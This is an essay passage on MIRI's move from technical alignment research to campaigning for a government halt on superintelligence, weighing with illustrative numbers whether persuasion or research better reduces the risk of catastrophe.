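MIRI turned from technical research to public persuasion after the research had, by its own account, gone badly. In 2020 Nate Soares wrote that a line of research MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In a 2024 strategy statement, MIRI ranked policy as its first priority, communication second and research third. Much of its remaining research concerns how governments could agree on a halt and verify it.

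MIRI spends most of its effort trying to change society's response. At first, this seems to fit badly with Bensinger's thesis that the argument for ruin rests mostly on technical claims and little on that response.

But the harder MIRI thinks alignment is, the more reason it has to work on preventing anyone from building superintelligence. Its campaign can be worth trying even if MIRI expects it to fail. To use invented numbers, suppose ruin is 95 percent likely without a halt and 40 percent likely with one, and that a campaign would raise the chance of a halt from 5 to 7 percent. The campaign would reduce the risk of ruin by 1.1 percentage points. If the same people working on research could raise the chance of solving alignment in time from only 1 to 1.5 percent, they would reduce the risk by at most half a point. The best use of MIRI's effort therefore depends on what that effort can change,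 which is a different question from what makes ruin likely.

MIRI's change of strategy weakens any claim that society is a minor part of the problem. MIRI now treats a government response as the main hope of survival, so it must think that enough leaders could change their minds, even if it considers this unlikely. This seems to strengthen Stefan Schubert's complaint that a list of reasons for expecting ruin should discuss society at length.

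The campaign also depends on stronger assumptions about society than the forecast did. To predict failure, Bensinger had to assume only that governments would do nothing extraordinary. To choose a campaign, MIRI has to judge whether blunt warnings persuade officials or put them off, whether smaller restrictions lead toward a halt or replace it, and whether convinced leaders would keep an agreement for decades. Its years of work on alignment give it no special expertise on these questions. Someone could accept everything MIRI believes about superintelligence and still think that Plan A, with its promise of cures and wealth, has a better chance of winning governments over.

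MIRI's failed research may be evidence that alignment is very hard, since capable people worked on it for years. But much of that research sought a mathematical theory of ideal reasoning, so its failure is weaker evidence about whether developers can align systems by training, testing and monitoring them. Evidence on that question has to come from the companies that build such systems and from people who study them independently.
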